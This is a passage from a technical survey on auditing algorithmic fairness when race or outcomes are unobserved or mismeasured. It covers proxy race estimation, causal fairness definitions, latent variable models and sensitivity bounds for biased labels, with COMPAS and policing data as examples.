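Stronger assumptions can narrow the range. McCartan and colleagues assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. Suppose a lender approves 56% of applicants whose surname and address imply a 20% chance of belonging to group 1, and 44% of those with an 80% chance. Approval falls by 12 percentage points as the chance rises by 60. If surnames matter only through group membership, the approval rate for group 1 is therefore 20 points lower than for everyone else.

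The researchers tested their method on North Carolina voters. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters. Using the same race probabilities, the most popular existing method estimated the gap at 24.1 points and the new method estimated it at 48.5. The new method's assumption fails if decision-makers discriminate by name. It can also fail when a broad category such as "Asian" combines groups with different surnames and incomes.

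*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) uses a similar approach but can leave out addresses, since neighbourhood may affect approval for reasons other than race. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgages, its method and income-adjusted race probabilities together reduced the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2.

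A study of American tax audits combines weighting with a comparison of this kind. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analysed about 148 million returns for 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black. They calculated the gap in audit rates once by weighting and once from the slope of a regression of audits on that probability. The true gap lies between the two results if two conditions hold:

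- among taxpayers with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often
- among taxpayers of the same race, it audits those with a higher estimated probability more often

The estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The bounds from Kallus and colleagues' method were too wide to show which group was audited more often.

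### Linked records and trusted third parties

Elzayn and colleagues could check their two conditions because they had self-reported race for some taxpayers. They matched names and addresses with North Carolina's voter file, which produced about 2.5 million linked records, and both conditions held in these records. They could also use this data to compare the estimated probabilities with the true shares and correct the estimates where necessary.

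Linkage requires a second dataset that records the protected attribute and enough identifying information to match people reliably. Only 47% of the records had a unique match, and registered voters in one state may differ from taxpayers elsewhere. In some checks, the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the national population, but reweighting can correct only for recorded differences.

Linked records are also sensitive, so the organisation under audit may not be the right one to hold them. For the tax study, Treasury economists handled the identifiable data and gave the other researchers anonymised results. A trusted third party could make this arrangement permanent by holding records of people's race or sex, linking them to a company's decisions and returning only the audit results. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation has explored such intermediaries,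 and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* recommends them as an alternative to guessing.

A third party needs secure systems, legal permission to collect and link the data, and enough public trust that people will disclose their group. It could improve an audit with only a representative sample, by measuring how often the guessed labels are right and whether the lender treats correctly and incorrectly labelled members of the same group differently. But if people who distrust lenders are less likely to answer, the sample may leave out many of the applicants whose treatment the audit is meant to examine.

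## Causal definitions of fairness and what they need

An auditor who knows each person's group can accurately measure a gap between groups without knowing what caused it. Causal definitions of fairness depend on what would have happened if someone's protected attribute had been different. Working that out requires a causal model, and a wrong model can lead to a wrong answer.

### Counterfactual fairness

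Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. In symbols, the score R must satisfy

P(R(A ← a) = r | X = x, A = a) = P(R(A ← a′) = r | X = x, A = a), for every score r and every other group a′

where R(A ← a′) is the score the person would have received with A set to a′. Both sides condition on the person's actual records, so the equation compares people with their counterfactual selves and not with members of the other group.

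One of the paper's examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. To put numbers on this, suppose the two groups are equally large, aggressiveness U has mean 0 and variance 1, and

- X := 2A + U
- Y := 100U

where X is the strength of a driver's preference for red cars and Y is the annual cost of their claims, in dollars above or below the average. If the insurer predicts Y from X alone, the best linear score is 50X − 50. If it also uses group membership, the best score is 100X − 200A.

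Take a driver in group 1 with X = 2. Checking whether a score is fair to this driver involves three steps:

1. Abduction: use the driver's records to work out the background variables. Here U = X − 2A = 0, so the driver is no more aggressive than average.
2. Action: replace the equation for the protected attribute with A := 0 and leave the other equations unchanged.
3. Prediction: recalculate everything that depends on A. The driver's preference for red cars falls to X = 0, and the score follows from that.

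| Score | Actual driver (A = 1, X = 2) | Counterfactual self (A = 0, X = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 50X − 50 | +$50 | −$50 |
| 100X − 200A | $0 | $0 |

The score that ignores race is unfair to this driver, and the score that uses race is fair, because subtracting 200A removes what race added to the preference for red cars. An auditor who changed only the group label on the driver's file would reach the opposite verdict, because the score that ignores race would stay at $50 while the score that uses it would rise from $0 to $200. That test keeps X at 2, so it compares the driver with a more aggressive member of group 0.

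Kusner and colleagues prove that a score is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that the protected attribute does not influence. Background variables such as U qualify, so a developer can estimate them from the records and train a model on the estimates.

The researchers tried this on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades. They believed that race and sex influenced both entrance test scores and college grades, so they could not use any recorded input directly. One of their models therefore assumed that an unobserved variable, knowledge, affected the scores and grades. Another used only the part of each score and grade that race and sex did not predict. The typical prediction errors of these models were 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every input and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. The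 constraint made the predictions less accurate, but the experiment doesn't show that they were fair to real students, because it assumed the causal model was correct.

### Splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects

Counterfactual fairness forbids all influence of the protected attribute, but people often object only to some of it. For example, an applicant's sex can affect admission directly or through the applicant's choice of department. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) sets out a general way to separate such influences.

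The standard fairness model is a template that sorts the variables into four sets: the protected attribute A, the outcome Y, the mediators W, which A may influence, and the confounders Z, which correlate with A although A does not influence them. In a study of pay, W might include education and Z might include age. A and Z can both influence W, and all three can influence Y. A and Z may share unrecorded causes, but the template rules out any other unrecorded common cause. The analyst doesn't have to draw the arrows inside W or Z, so the template is easier to fill in than a full causal graph.

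In the admissions example, either route could produce the same overall gap. Plečko and Bareinboim want measures that divide such a gap among the mechanisms behind it. Each measure should equal zero when its mechanism is absent.

A small pay example shows how the division works. Suppose the average age of a company's staff is 40 in group 0 and 42 in group 1, and, leaving out random variation,

- W := Z/10 + A
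- Y := 30 + 4A + 0.2Z + 3W

where Z is age, W is job grade and Y is pay in thousands of dollars. Average pay is $50,000 in group 0 and $58,000 in group 1. We can get from one figure to the other by switching on one route at a time:

| Group 0's staff | Average age | Average grade | Average pay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 40 | 4 | $50,000 | |
| With group 1's treatment in the pay equation | 40 | 4 | $54,000 | $4,000 (direct) |
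| With group 1's promotions as well | 40 | 5 | $57,000 | $3,000 (indirect) |
| With group 1's ages as well | 42 | 5.2 | $58,000 | $1,000 (spurious) |

The direct effect in the second row has the formula

E[Y(A ← 1, W(A ← 0))] − E[Y(A ← 0)]

The first term describes people the company pays as members of group 1, but with the grades they would have had in group 0. Nobody can observe such people, but the equations determine what they would earn. The spurious effect is the part of the gap that would remain if group membership had no influence on anything.

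In this example, the effects of the routes add up. But if the company gave group 1 a larger bonus at higher grades, the size of each effect would depend on which route the analyst switched first. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average the results of switching in both directions.

They applied the method to 2018 census data on American government employees, in which men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The estimated direct effect was $9,980, the indirect effect through family status, education and work was $5,126, and the spurious effect of age, race and nationality was −$1,675. Adding the three gives about $13,400, but the paper's formula subtracts the spurious effect, which would give about $16,800, so the sign of that effect is doubtful. "Direct" means only that the effect did not pass through a recorded mediator. If men and women did different jobs that the data put in the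 same category, the resulting difference in pay would count as direct.

An average effect can also hide discrimination. In another of the paper's examples, a startup prefers men among younger applicants and women among older ones, and each preference raises the favored group's chance of a job by 20 percentage points. The two preferences cancel out, so the average direct effect is zero. Calculating the effect separately for each age group reveals both preferences.

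### Path-specific fairness

Under path-specific fairness, the protected attribute's influence counts only along paths that someone has judged unfair. In the pay example, the unfair part of the gap is the direct $4,000 if everyone accepts job grade as a reason for higher pay, but $7,000 if the company promoted group 1 unfairly. Kusner and colleagues give a path-specific version of their definition, in which variables that are not on any unfair path keep their actual values while the protected attribute changes. As with unresolved discrimination, which paths are unfair cannot be determined from the data.

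This version detects discrimination that the original definition misses. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company where women perform one unit better than men because of their sex, while a biased executive adds one unit to men's pay. Each employee's pay would stay the same if their sex were different, so pay is counterfactually fair, even though women earn one unit less than men who perform equally well. A path-specific test that holds performance fixed detects this gap.

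Corrections based on demographic parity have a similar weakness. If a developer removed the pay gap by subtracting $8,000 from every prediction for group 1, the direct effect would become −$4,000 and would only offset the other two effects. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, in a linear model with randomly chosen coefficients, the most accurate linear predictor that satisfies demographic parity almost never has direct, indirect and spurious effects that are all zero. They also tried three standard correction methods on the COMPAS data. All three substantially reduced the overall gap between racial groups but left some of the separate effects in place.

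### Adding the true outcome to the graph

The criteria so far treat Y as the outcome that matters. If Y is a flawed record of the true outcome, Y*, the graph also needs a node for Y* and an arrow from Y* to Y. If group membership, A, affects the true outcome, another arrow runs from A to Y*. Measurement bias adds an arrow directly from A to Y.

Suppose that because of worse living conditions, every patient in group 1 has two more illnesses than they would have had in group 0, and that doctors miss two illnesses in every patient in group 1. The hospital uses the recorded number of illnesses as its score:

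- Y* := U + 2A
- Y := Y* − 2A
- R := Y

A patient with five illnesses gets a score of 3 in group 1 but 5 in group 0. The score is still counterfactually fair, because if the group 1 patient had belonged to group 0, they would have had three illnesses, the doctors would have recorded all three, and the score would still have been 3. An auditor who has only A, Y and R will find no total, direct, indirect or spurious effect. A causal criterion calculated only from recorded variables therefore misses the same measurement bias that the statistical metrics miss.

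In the full graph, group membership adds 2 to the score through need and subtracts 2 through how need is recorded. An auditor who accepts need as a reason for giving care could use a path-specific criterion to object only to the recording effect. But if only Y is recorded, the paths A → Y* → Y and A → Y merge into a single arrow from A to Y.

Counterfactual fairness can correct a biased label if group membership has no real effect on the true outcome. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. They assume that some neighbourhoods have higher arrest rates because they are policed more heavily, and that offending does not differ by race. Under those assumptions, removing the influence of race from the prediction removes error. In the hospital, the same correction would also remove a real difference in need. An auditor cannot tell from the recorded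 data which situation applies.

### Latent variable models of the true outcome

An auditor who has several imperfect records of the same outcome may be able to estimate the true outcome, Y*, with a latent variable model. The model treats Y* as an unobserved common cause of the records, which are called indicators. It usually assumes that the indicators are independent of one another among people with the same Y*, so any correlation between them comes from Y*.

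Three indicators are enough to show how this works. Suppose that within one group each indicator is a multiple of need plus its own error. The covariance of two indicators, which measures how far they vary together, is 6 for the first and second, 3 for the first and third, and 2 for the second and third. The part of the first indicator's variance that comes from need is then

6 × 3 / 2 = 9

If the indicator's total variance is 12, need accounts for three quarters of it and error for the rest. Although nobody has observed need, an analyst can use the assumption about the errors to work out how closely each indicator follows it.

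Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, applied such a model to the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released with their study of health costs. They first built a cost-based score that ranked patients much as the commercial algorithm did, with a rank correlation of 0.82. To correct the score for race, they included race when estimating the model, then set it to the same value for every patient when making predictions. Patients with the same medical history now got the same score regardless of race, but Black patients still had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, a gap that the correction had narrowed only slightly.

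Next they replaced cost with latent health, which they estimated from eight indicators: total costs, avoidable costs, the number of active chronic conditions, and measures of blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia, kidney function and cholesterol. With the same correction for race, most of the remaining unfairness disappeared. The abstract states that the model removed it, while the body more cautiously says the problem was largely solved.

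The researchers also tested for measurement bias by adding an arrow from race to an individual indicator. Adding an arrow to total costs significantly improved the model's fit, and the estimate implied that white patients cost 21.9% more than equally healthy Black patients. (A caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the text matches what Obermeyer and colleagues found.) Avoidable costs and kidney function showed little bias. The number of chronic conditions showed a large group difference, which is a problem because the researchers had used that number to judge the cost-based score. Adding the arrows did not make the predicted scores fairer.

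These results depend on the independence assumption. Costs and diagnosed conditions both rise when a patient sees doctors more often, whatever the patient's health. Suppose this raised the covariance of the first two indicators in the earlier example from 6 to 8. The calculation would then give 8 × 3 / 2 = 12, which is the indicator's entire variance, and an analyst would conclude that the indicator contained no error.

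The model also needs some indicators that group membership does not affect directly. Suppose patients in group 1 live far from any doctor, so all their indicators understate illness. The data would look the same if these patients were healthier, so the model would estimate that they were. Testing one indicator at a time does not avoid the problem, because each test uses the other indicators to estimate how healthy the two groups are.

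*Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) analyses the equivalent failure in experiments. If a treatment changes one indicator by a route that bypasses the latent variable, a model that ignores this route gives a biased estimate of the treatment's effect, even when a simple comparison of a sound indicator would have been meaningful. The paper recommends collecting more valid measurements and allowing some indicators to reflect more than one trait.

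### Can anyone intervene on race or sex?

Every counterfactual so far has set A to a different value. Critics, including Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, question whether this makes sense for race or sex. Nobody can change a patient's race and let the effects follow, as a hospital can when it changes how often a patient visits. Race can shape where people grow up, how teachers treat them and whom they know, so it is hard to say what someone would have been like with a different race, or whether they would still be the same person. Drawing an arrow from sex to certain roles and expectations is also a mistake if they are part of what a society means by being a woman, because the arrow treats them as effects of sex.

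Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be possible alone even if nobody could carry out all of them together. For instance, researchers can randomise the names on job applications, which changes the race an employer perceives. Plečko and Bareinboim add that nobody proposes to change people's race, and that the counterfactual has a definite meaning once someone specifies a causal model.

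The example of names supports claims about direct effects, because it isolates how a decision-maker responds to race. It gives much less support to full counterfactual fairness, which requires recalculating everything that race has influenced in a person's life, including education and grades. A specified model gives that calculation a definite result, but the critics doubt that any such model describes something real. Auditors can partly avoid the dispute by intervening on a proxy such as a name or postcode, as in Kilbertus and colleagues' definition of proxy discrimination.

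### Hidden causes and untestable equations

A causal analysis can go wrong if the graph leaves out a common cause. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that gives applicants an aptitude test and then a hiring score. Being in group 1 directly adds a point to an applicant's hiring score, but an unrecorded factor related to age takes a point off for the same applicants. Applicants with equal test results therefore get equal hiring scores on average, whatever their group, and an analyst who used the standard fairness model would find no direct discrimination.

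At the second company, group membership has no effect on the hiring score. The unrecorded factor instead adds a point to the test results of group 1. Among applicants with equal test results, those in group 1 get hiring scores one point lower than the others, and the analyst would wrongly report discrimination against them. This error comes from measurement bias in an input.

Even a correct and complete graph may not be enough for counterfactual fairness. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the company where women perform one unit better than men, a man performs one unit better than the average man. If he had been a woman, he might have performed one unit better than the average woman, or one unit worse. Both possibilities can fit the same graph and the same data, because each person belongs to only one group. In the first case, his pay would have been the same had he been a woman. In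 the second, it would have been two units lower.

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, when there are mediators, we generally cannot answer such questions about individuals from data and a graph. The average direct, indirect and spurious effects are identifiable if the standard fairness model holds, which is one reason they prefer these averages. Kusner and colleagues accept that structural equations are generally untestable, even with experimental data on every variable. They describe causal models as provisional and suggest making a predictor approximately fair under several competing models at once.

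Defenders of the causal approach also say that other methods rely on unstated assumptions. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that causal models make explicit the assumptions behind intuitive notions of fairness, and that a notion that conflicts with the real causes can lead to bad outcomes. For example, someone who compares applicants with equal test results assumes that the results mean the same in both groups. Drawing a causal graph opens that assumption to criticism but provides no evidence that it is true. An auditor can also calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

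### When causal constraints make a policy worse

A system that meets a causal criterion can also do worse on other goals. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), by Nilforoshan and colleagues, examines decision-makers who broadly agree on what they want but differ in how much they value diversity. A policy is Pareto dominated if there is a feasible alternative that all of them consider at least as good and at least one considers better. The paper proves under fairly mild assumptions, and shows with data, that a policy constrained to be causally fair is Pareto dominated, and that every such decision-maker would prefer an alternative.

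Suppose a college has 100 places. A policy that satisfies a causal fairness criterion would produce 70 graduates and admit 20 minority students, while another feasible policy would produce 75 graduates and admit 25 minority students. Decision-makers would prefer the second policy whether they value only graduation or care mainly about diversity. In the setting the paper studies, the policies that cannot be improved on both counts in this way set a separate admission threshold for each group.

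The law school example suggests how a causal constraint can have this effect. If race and sex influence every recorded input, a college that may use only inputs they don't influence cannot tell applicants apart. Unless it estimates background variables, it has to give everyone the same chance of admission, and it would then admit fewer of the students likely to graduate.

The finding is that causal fairness leaves all the decision-makers in the class worse off, although people sometimes summarise it as leaving everyone worse off. With a fixed number of places, some applicants admitted under the causally fair policy would lose their places under the alternative. The decision-makers in the paper also judge a policy by its results, so the finding gives little reason to reject causal fairness to someone who thinks that influence along a certain path is wrong whatever its consequences. And the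 comparison needs a sound measure of those results. If a college measured success by a label that understated one group's achievements, a policy could appear to be dominated when it was not.

### How much authority a causal claim deserves

Defensible causal graphs can lead to different conclusions, and an organisation still has to decide what to do. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues propose that the authority of a fairness claim should depend on how well it survives such disagreement. They require analysts to disclose the assumptions and omissions that matter to a claim, keep the claim open to challenge from other defensible graphs, and accept "unresolved" as a legitimate finding. The strength of the claim and of any action based on it should also be in proportion to the evidence.

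The researchers demonstrate the problem on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They ran three causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer a graph from patterns of dependence in the data. All three received the same variables:

| Algorithm | What the graph showed about causes of salary |
|---|---|
| PC | Sex affects salary directly, and also through variables such as marital status and working hours |
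| GES | Sex affects salary directly; no path leads from race to salary |
| FCI | Only marital status has a fully directed path to salary; the roles of race, sex and age are unresolved |

GES found no path from race to salary in these data. Zanna and colleagues would let an analyst who ran only GES report that result, but not conclude that race does not affect salary. The dataset contains nothing about inherited wealth or unequal access to education, so race could affect salary in ways that no graph of the recorded variables would show.

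Some of the three graphs may be more credible than others. The algorithms make different assumptions, and FCI leaves more arrows undecided partly because it allows for unrecorded common causes. Analysts can also reject a graph that contradicts established facts, such as one in which a person's salary affects their age. *Causal Humility* recommends comparing only graphs that remain plausible after such checks, so someone still has to decide which ones qualify.

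The paper proposes a document called a Causal Card to keep the doubts about a claim attached to it. The card records the claim, the graphs considered, the main assumptions and omissions, and whether the conclusion changes from one graph to another. It then classes the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and states what the organisation did in response. When a claim is unresolved, an organisation may still reasonably take precautions against a serious harm that it cannot prove. But it should not say the system is fair just because it found no unfairness under one graph.

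The card also has a place for known proxies and assumptions about measurement. Agreement among the three algorithms could not have replaced that entry, because they all used the recorded variables and would have treated the same error in a record as correct data.

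## How much measurement error would overturn a fairness finding

An auditor who suspects that a label is biased often cannot measure the true outcome, but can work out how much error would change the audit's conclusion. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. The auditor assumes a certain amount of error, considers every way it could have arisen, and reports the lowest and highest values the metric could take. The auditor then repeats the calculation with larger amounts to find when the conclusion stops holding.

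*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) takes this approach from causal inference and applies it to fairness metrics calculated from a faulty label.

### Bounds on the true error rates

The method assumes that errors go in one direction. Everyone with a positive label has the outcome, but some people with a negative label have it too. If the label is rearrest, this means police never arrest an innocent person. Fogliato and colleagues admit that this is implausible but make the assumption to keep the formulas simple.

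Let α be the share of a group who have the outcome but a negative label. The auditor doesn't know how many of these hidden cases the system selected, so the method considers every possibility. In the audit of 2,000 patients, the hospital had these records for group 1:

| Share of the group | Selected | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled in need | 32% | 8% |
| Labelled not in need | 6% | 54% |

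The recorded false negative rate is 8/40, or 20%. Suppose α is 5%, so 45% of the group need care, not the recorded 40%. If the model selected all the hidden cases, it missed only the recorded 8% of the group, and the true rate is 8/45, or 18%. If it selected none of them, it missed 13% of the group, and the true rate is 13/45, or 29%.

Write p₁₁ and p₁₀ for the shares of the group with a positive label whom the system did and did not select, and p₀₁ and p₀₀ for the same shares with a negative label. The bounds are

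- p₁₀/(p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ true FNR ≤ (p₁₀ + α)/(p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)
- (p₀₁ − α)/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ true FPR ≤ p₀₁/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)
- p₁₁/(p₀₁ + p₁₁) ≤ true PPV ≤ (p₁₁ + α)/(p₀₁ + p₁₁)

These formulas apply when α is no larger than p₀₁ or p₀₀. Above that, some of the extreme cases are impossible and the auditor has to leave them out, as in the last column here:

| | Recorded | α = 1% | α = 5% | α = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
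| False negative rate | 20% | 20–22% | 18–29% | 53–60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 8–10% | 2–11% | 0–30% |
| Positive predictive value | 84% | 84–87% | 84–97% | 84–100% |

In that example, the actual values were 40% for α and 55% for the false negative rate. The range for the false negative rate is narrow because the model selected only 6% of those labelled negative, so it must have missed most of the hidden cases. The same amount of error leaves the false positive rate almost unknown.

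The true false negative rate is a weighted average of the recorded rate and the rate at which the system misses hidden cases. It is higher than the recorded rate whenever the system misses hidden cases more often than recorded ones, which Fogliato and colleagues expect is usually true.

Each group's bounds depend only on the errors in that group, so an auditor comparing two groups needs a value of α for each. Group 0's labels were all correct, and its false negative rate was also 20%. With α at 5% in group 1, the recorded gap is zero, but the true gap could be anywhere from 2 points in group 1's favour to 9 points against it.

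### The COMPAS dispute with hidden reoffending

ProPublica criticised COMPAS for its unequal error rates, and the score's defenders replied that it satisfied predictive parity and calibration. In the Florida data, white defendants had a false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 48%, while Black defendants had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Black defendants also had a higher recorded reoffending rate, so some people concluded that this difference caused the gaps in error rates, which might disappear if the two groups reoffended equally often.

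Fogliato and colleagues tested this idea by assuming that the groups reoffended equally often. They treated the records for Black defendants as complete and set α to 0.12 for white defendants, which raises the white rate from 39% to 51%. Almost a quarter of white reoffenders would then have escaped rearrest. With these rounded figures, the formulas give white defendants a true false negative rate between 37% and 60% and a true false positive rate between 4% and 29%. No arrangement of the hidden cases makes either error rate equal across the groups, and most arrangements make the disparities larger than recorded.

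No value of α shrinks both gaps, because the false positive gap shrinks only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of the hidden white reoffenders as high risk, and the false negative gap shrinks only if it rated more than 52% of them as high risk. So even equal rates of offending would not refute ProPublica's charge against COMPAS. The analysis doesn't show that the groups offended equally often, and if Black defendants also had unrecorded offences, their error rates would be uncertain too.

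Less measurement error would overturn the finding that COMPAS was calibrated. Analysts usually check calibration by testing whether race still predicts rearrest among defendants with the same score. In one version of this test, an α of 0.04 could produce a significant racial difference if the hidden cases had certain scores, and an α of about 0.07 was enough whatever their scores. In another version, 20 hidden white reoffenders were enough if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. When the hidden cases at each score were limited to a tenth of the recorded ones, it took 30, spread over scores 6, 7 and 8. But these are tests of statistical significance, so even a small departure from calibration can cause a failure.

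Hidden cases can also explain away an apparent bias. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission found that its risk tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have the tool, so they built one from the commission's data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. It showed the same pattern in 55,031 offenders held back from training. If 1,001 white reoffenders (6.9% of all white reoffenders) had gone unrecorded, the tool could have been calibrated for actual reoffending. That is the minimum number, and it would be enough only if most of the hidden cases had high scores. If α were above about 0.13, the tool would underestimate white offenders' risk. A commission that adjusted its scores to match the arrest records could therefore widen the gap in how it treated the two groups without making its predictions of reoffending any fairer.

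### How far arrests track offending

Whether this much error is realistic depends on how often offences lead to arrest. For drug offences, the evidence supports the direction of error assumed in the COMPAS analysis. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys suggesting that white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrested Black Americans for drug offences at more than twice the rate of white Americans.

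For violent crime, the recorded difference runs the other way. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, combined American police records from 2006 to 2015 with a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime and whether the police knew. About half of violent offences came to the attention of the police, and about one in five led to an arrest. For offences with a single offender, the shares that led to an arrest were:

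| Offence | Reported offences, white offender | Reported offences, Black offender | All offences, white offender | All offences, Black offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence | 24% | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| Robbery | 33% | 17% | 17% | 9% |
| Aggravated assault | 56% | 40% | 34% | 25% |
| Simple assault | 50% | 38% | 22% | 18% |

The last two columns are estimates, and those for sex offences are very imprecise because victims report so few of these offences. After the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of the crime, such as injuries and whether the victim knew the offender, a clear racial difference remained only for robbery.

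Much of the recorded gap in arrest rates between white and Black offenders comes from geography. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders than for Black offenders. But Memphis police made an arrest in 26% of cases and Nashville police in 54%. Within each city, the rates for the two groups were similar. Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with a Black offender and 5% of those with a white offender. A tool trained on rearrests across the state would therefore tend to underestimate the risk of reoffending for people in Memphis, whatever their race.

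The study suggests two possible reasons why police agencies with more Black offenders made fewer arrests. The agencies may have put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrusted the police may have been less willing to help. Agencies may also have recorded incidents differently, and some may have left out those that did not lead to an arrest.

Some researchers had recommended arrests for violent crime as the least biased available measure of offending. The table gives an auditor who uses that label good reason to allow for unrecorded reoffending among both Black and white defendants. For robbery, it would be hard to defend the COMPAS example's assumption that only white reoffending goes unrecorded.

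These arrest rates cannot replace α, because they are measured per offence and α is measured per person. If each offence has a 20% chance of leading to an arrest, someone who commits one offence has an 80% chance of avoiding arrest. Someone who commits five has a 33% chance if the arrests are independent. An auditor would need to know how often people reoffend to convert one figure into the other, but the police data do not identify individual offenders.

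### From a causal graph to an optimisation problem

The Fogliato bounds require a separate derivation for each metric and each kind of error. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates this work. The auditor draws a causal graph of how the recorded data differ from the data the audit needs, and sets a limit on the error, for example that at most 5% of labels are wrong. The program then finds the lowest and highest values the metric can take in any causal model that fits the graph, the limit and the recorded data.

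The search is manageable because the variables have only a few possible values. Within a group, a yes-or-no label can depend on the true outcome in four ways: it can match the outcome, be the opposite, always be positive or always be negative. However complicated the real causes are, the group is a mixture of these four types of people, so each possible model reduces to a list of proportions. The metric is a ratio of polynomials in those proportions, which standard optimisation software can bound. The bounds are valid even if the software stops early, although they may be wider than necessary.

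The method covers three kinds of bias. The first arises when the recorded outcome is a proxy, such as performance reviews that stand in for the quality of an employee's work. The second is selection bias, where the data omit part of the population, as when a bank knows about repayment only for the loans it approved. The third comes from policies outside the classifier. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest rates can cause some of the defaults that its model later predicts. Fawkes and colleagues examined standard fairness datasets that relate to a real decision. They classified 69% as having a proxy outcome, 85% as having selection bias, 85% as having bias from outside policies, and 61% as having all three.

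They first reproduced the COMPAS bounds, then changed the assumptions. If label errors are unrelated to the system's decision among people in the same group with the same true outcome, and all the errors go in one direction, the true false negative rate must equal the recorded one. For the hospital, this would mean that the model selects hidden cases at the same 80% rate as recorded ones, so the range of 18–29% would shrink to 20%.

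That precision would be misleading. Only 6% of group 1 had a negative label and a place in the programme, so under this assumption α could be at most 6%/0.8 = 7.5%. Its true value was 40%, because the model had learned the label's errors and mostly missed the hidden cases. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security and recommend always running an analysis with few assumptions first.

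They also measured how fragile the metrics were on 14 datasets, using three types of model trained to satisfy each metric. Even small amounts of bias in the data could make passing a metric meaningless. On the Adult income data, for example, they allowed for up to 5% wrong labels and 5% of the population missing when testing a model trained to satisfy equalized odds. The upper bound on the gap in error rates reached its maximum possible value. This is a worst case and doesn't mean the true gap was likely to be that large.

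Demographic parity was the most robust metric and predictive parity was generally the least, although the order varied between datasets. Predictive values can change a lot when a system selects few people. If it selects 5% of a group, hidden cases amounting to 2% of the group could raise the positive predictive value by 40 percentage points. Demographic parity does not use the outcome, so wrong labels cannot change it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the same property when outcomes are missing for part of the population. In that case, the data determine the gap in selection rates but give only a range for the error rates. Demographic parity is still not a good test for label bias, since the hospital's first model passed it.

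*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) also calculates bounds for causal criteria, specifically counterfactual fairness measures that observational data cannot determine exactly. It applies them to race, age and sex in the COMPAS data. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) treats unfairness in decisions as a kind of measurement error and includes a sensitivity analysis for cases where its assumptions fail.

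### Error in a variable used for adjustment

Faulty labels can overturn a finding, and so can adjusting for a badly measured common cause. *Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023) derives a formula for the resulting bias in a simple linear model. In the paper's example, an applicant's socio-economic status, Z, influences both political belief, A, and the hiring score, Y. Nobody has measured Z, so the auditor adjusts for the applicant's postcode, T, instead.

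Suppose every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Let β be the effect of Z on A, γ its effect on Y, and λ its effect on T. The estimated effect of political belief on hiring then differs from the true effect by

βγ(1 − λ²)/(1 − λ²β²)

If postcode captures status perfectly, λ = 1 and the bias is zero. If postcode is unrelated to status, λ = 0 and the bias is βγ, the same as with no adjustment. With β and γ both at 0.5, the unadjusted bias is 0.25. Even a seemingly good postcode measure, with λ = 0.8, leaves a bias of 0.11.

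The auditor can use the formula to find a tipping point for λ, as with α. If the estimated effect were 0.10 after adjusting for postcode, a λ of about 0.82 would mean that political belief had no effect. In this example, the error is the same for every political group at a given level of status. Such non-differential error can still create apparent discrimination when it affects a variable used for adjustment.

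Binkytė and colleagues give similar formulas for confounding, selection and interaction between two protected attributes. In their experiments on standard datasets, selection bias, which comes from conditioning on a common effect of the protected attribute and the outcome, was sometimes large enough to reverse the direction of the apparent discrimination. They tested the measurement formula only on synthetic data, because none of their causal graphs for the standard datasets contained a suitable common cause that was badly measured. An auditor who uses the measurement formula needs values for β, γ and λ, and cannot estimate them without some information about Z.

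### Wide ranges and the choice of α

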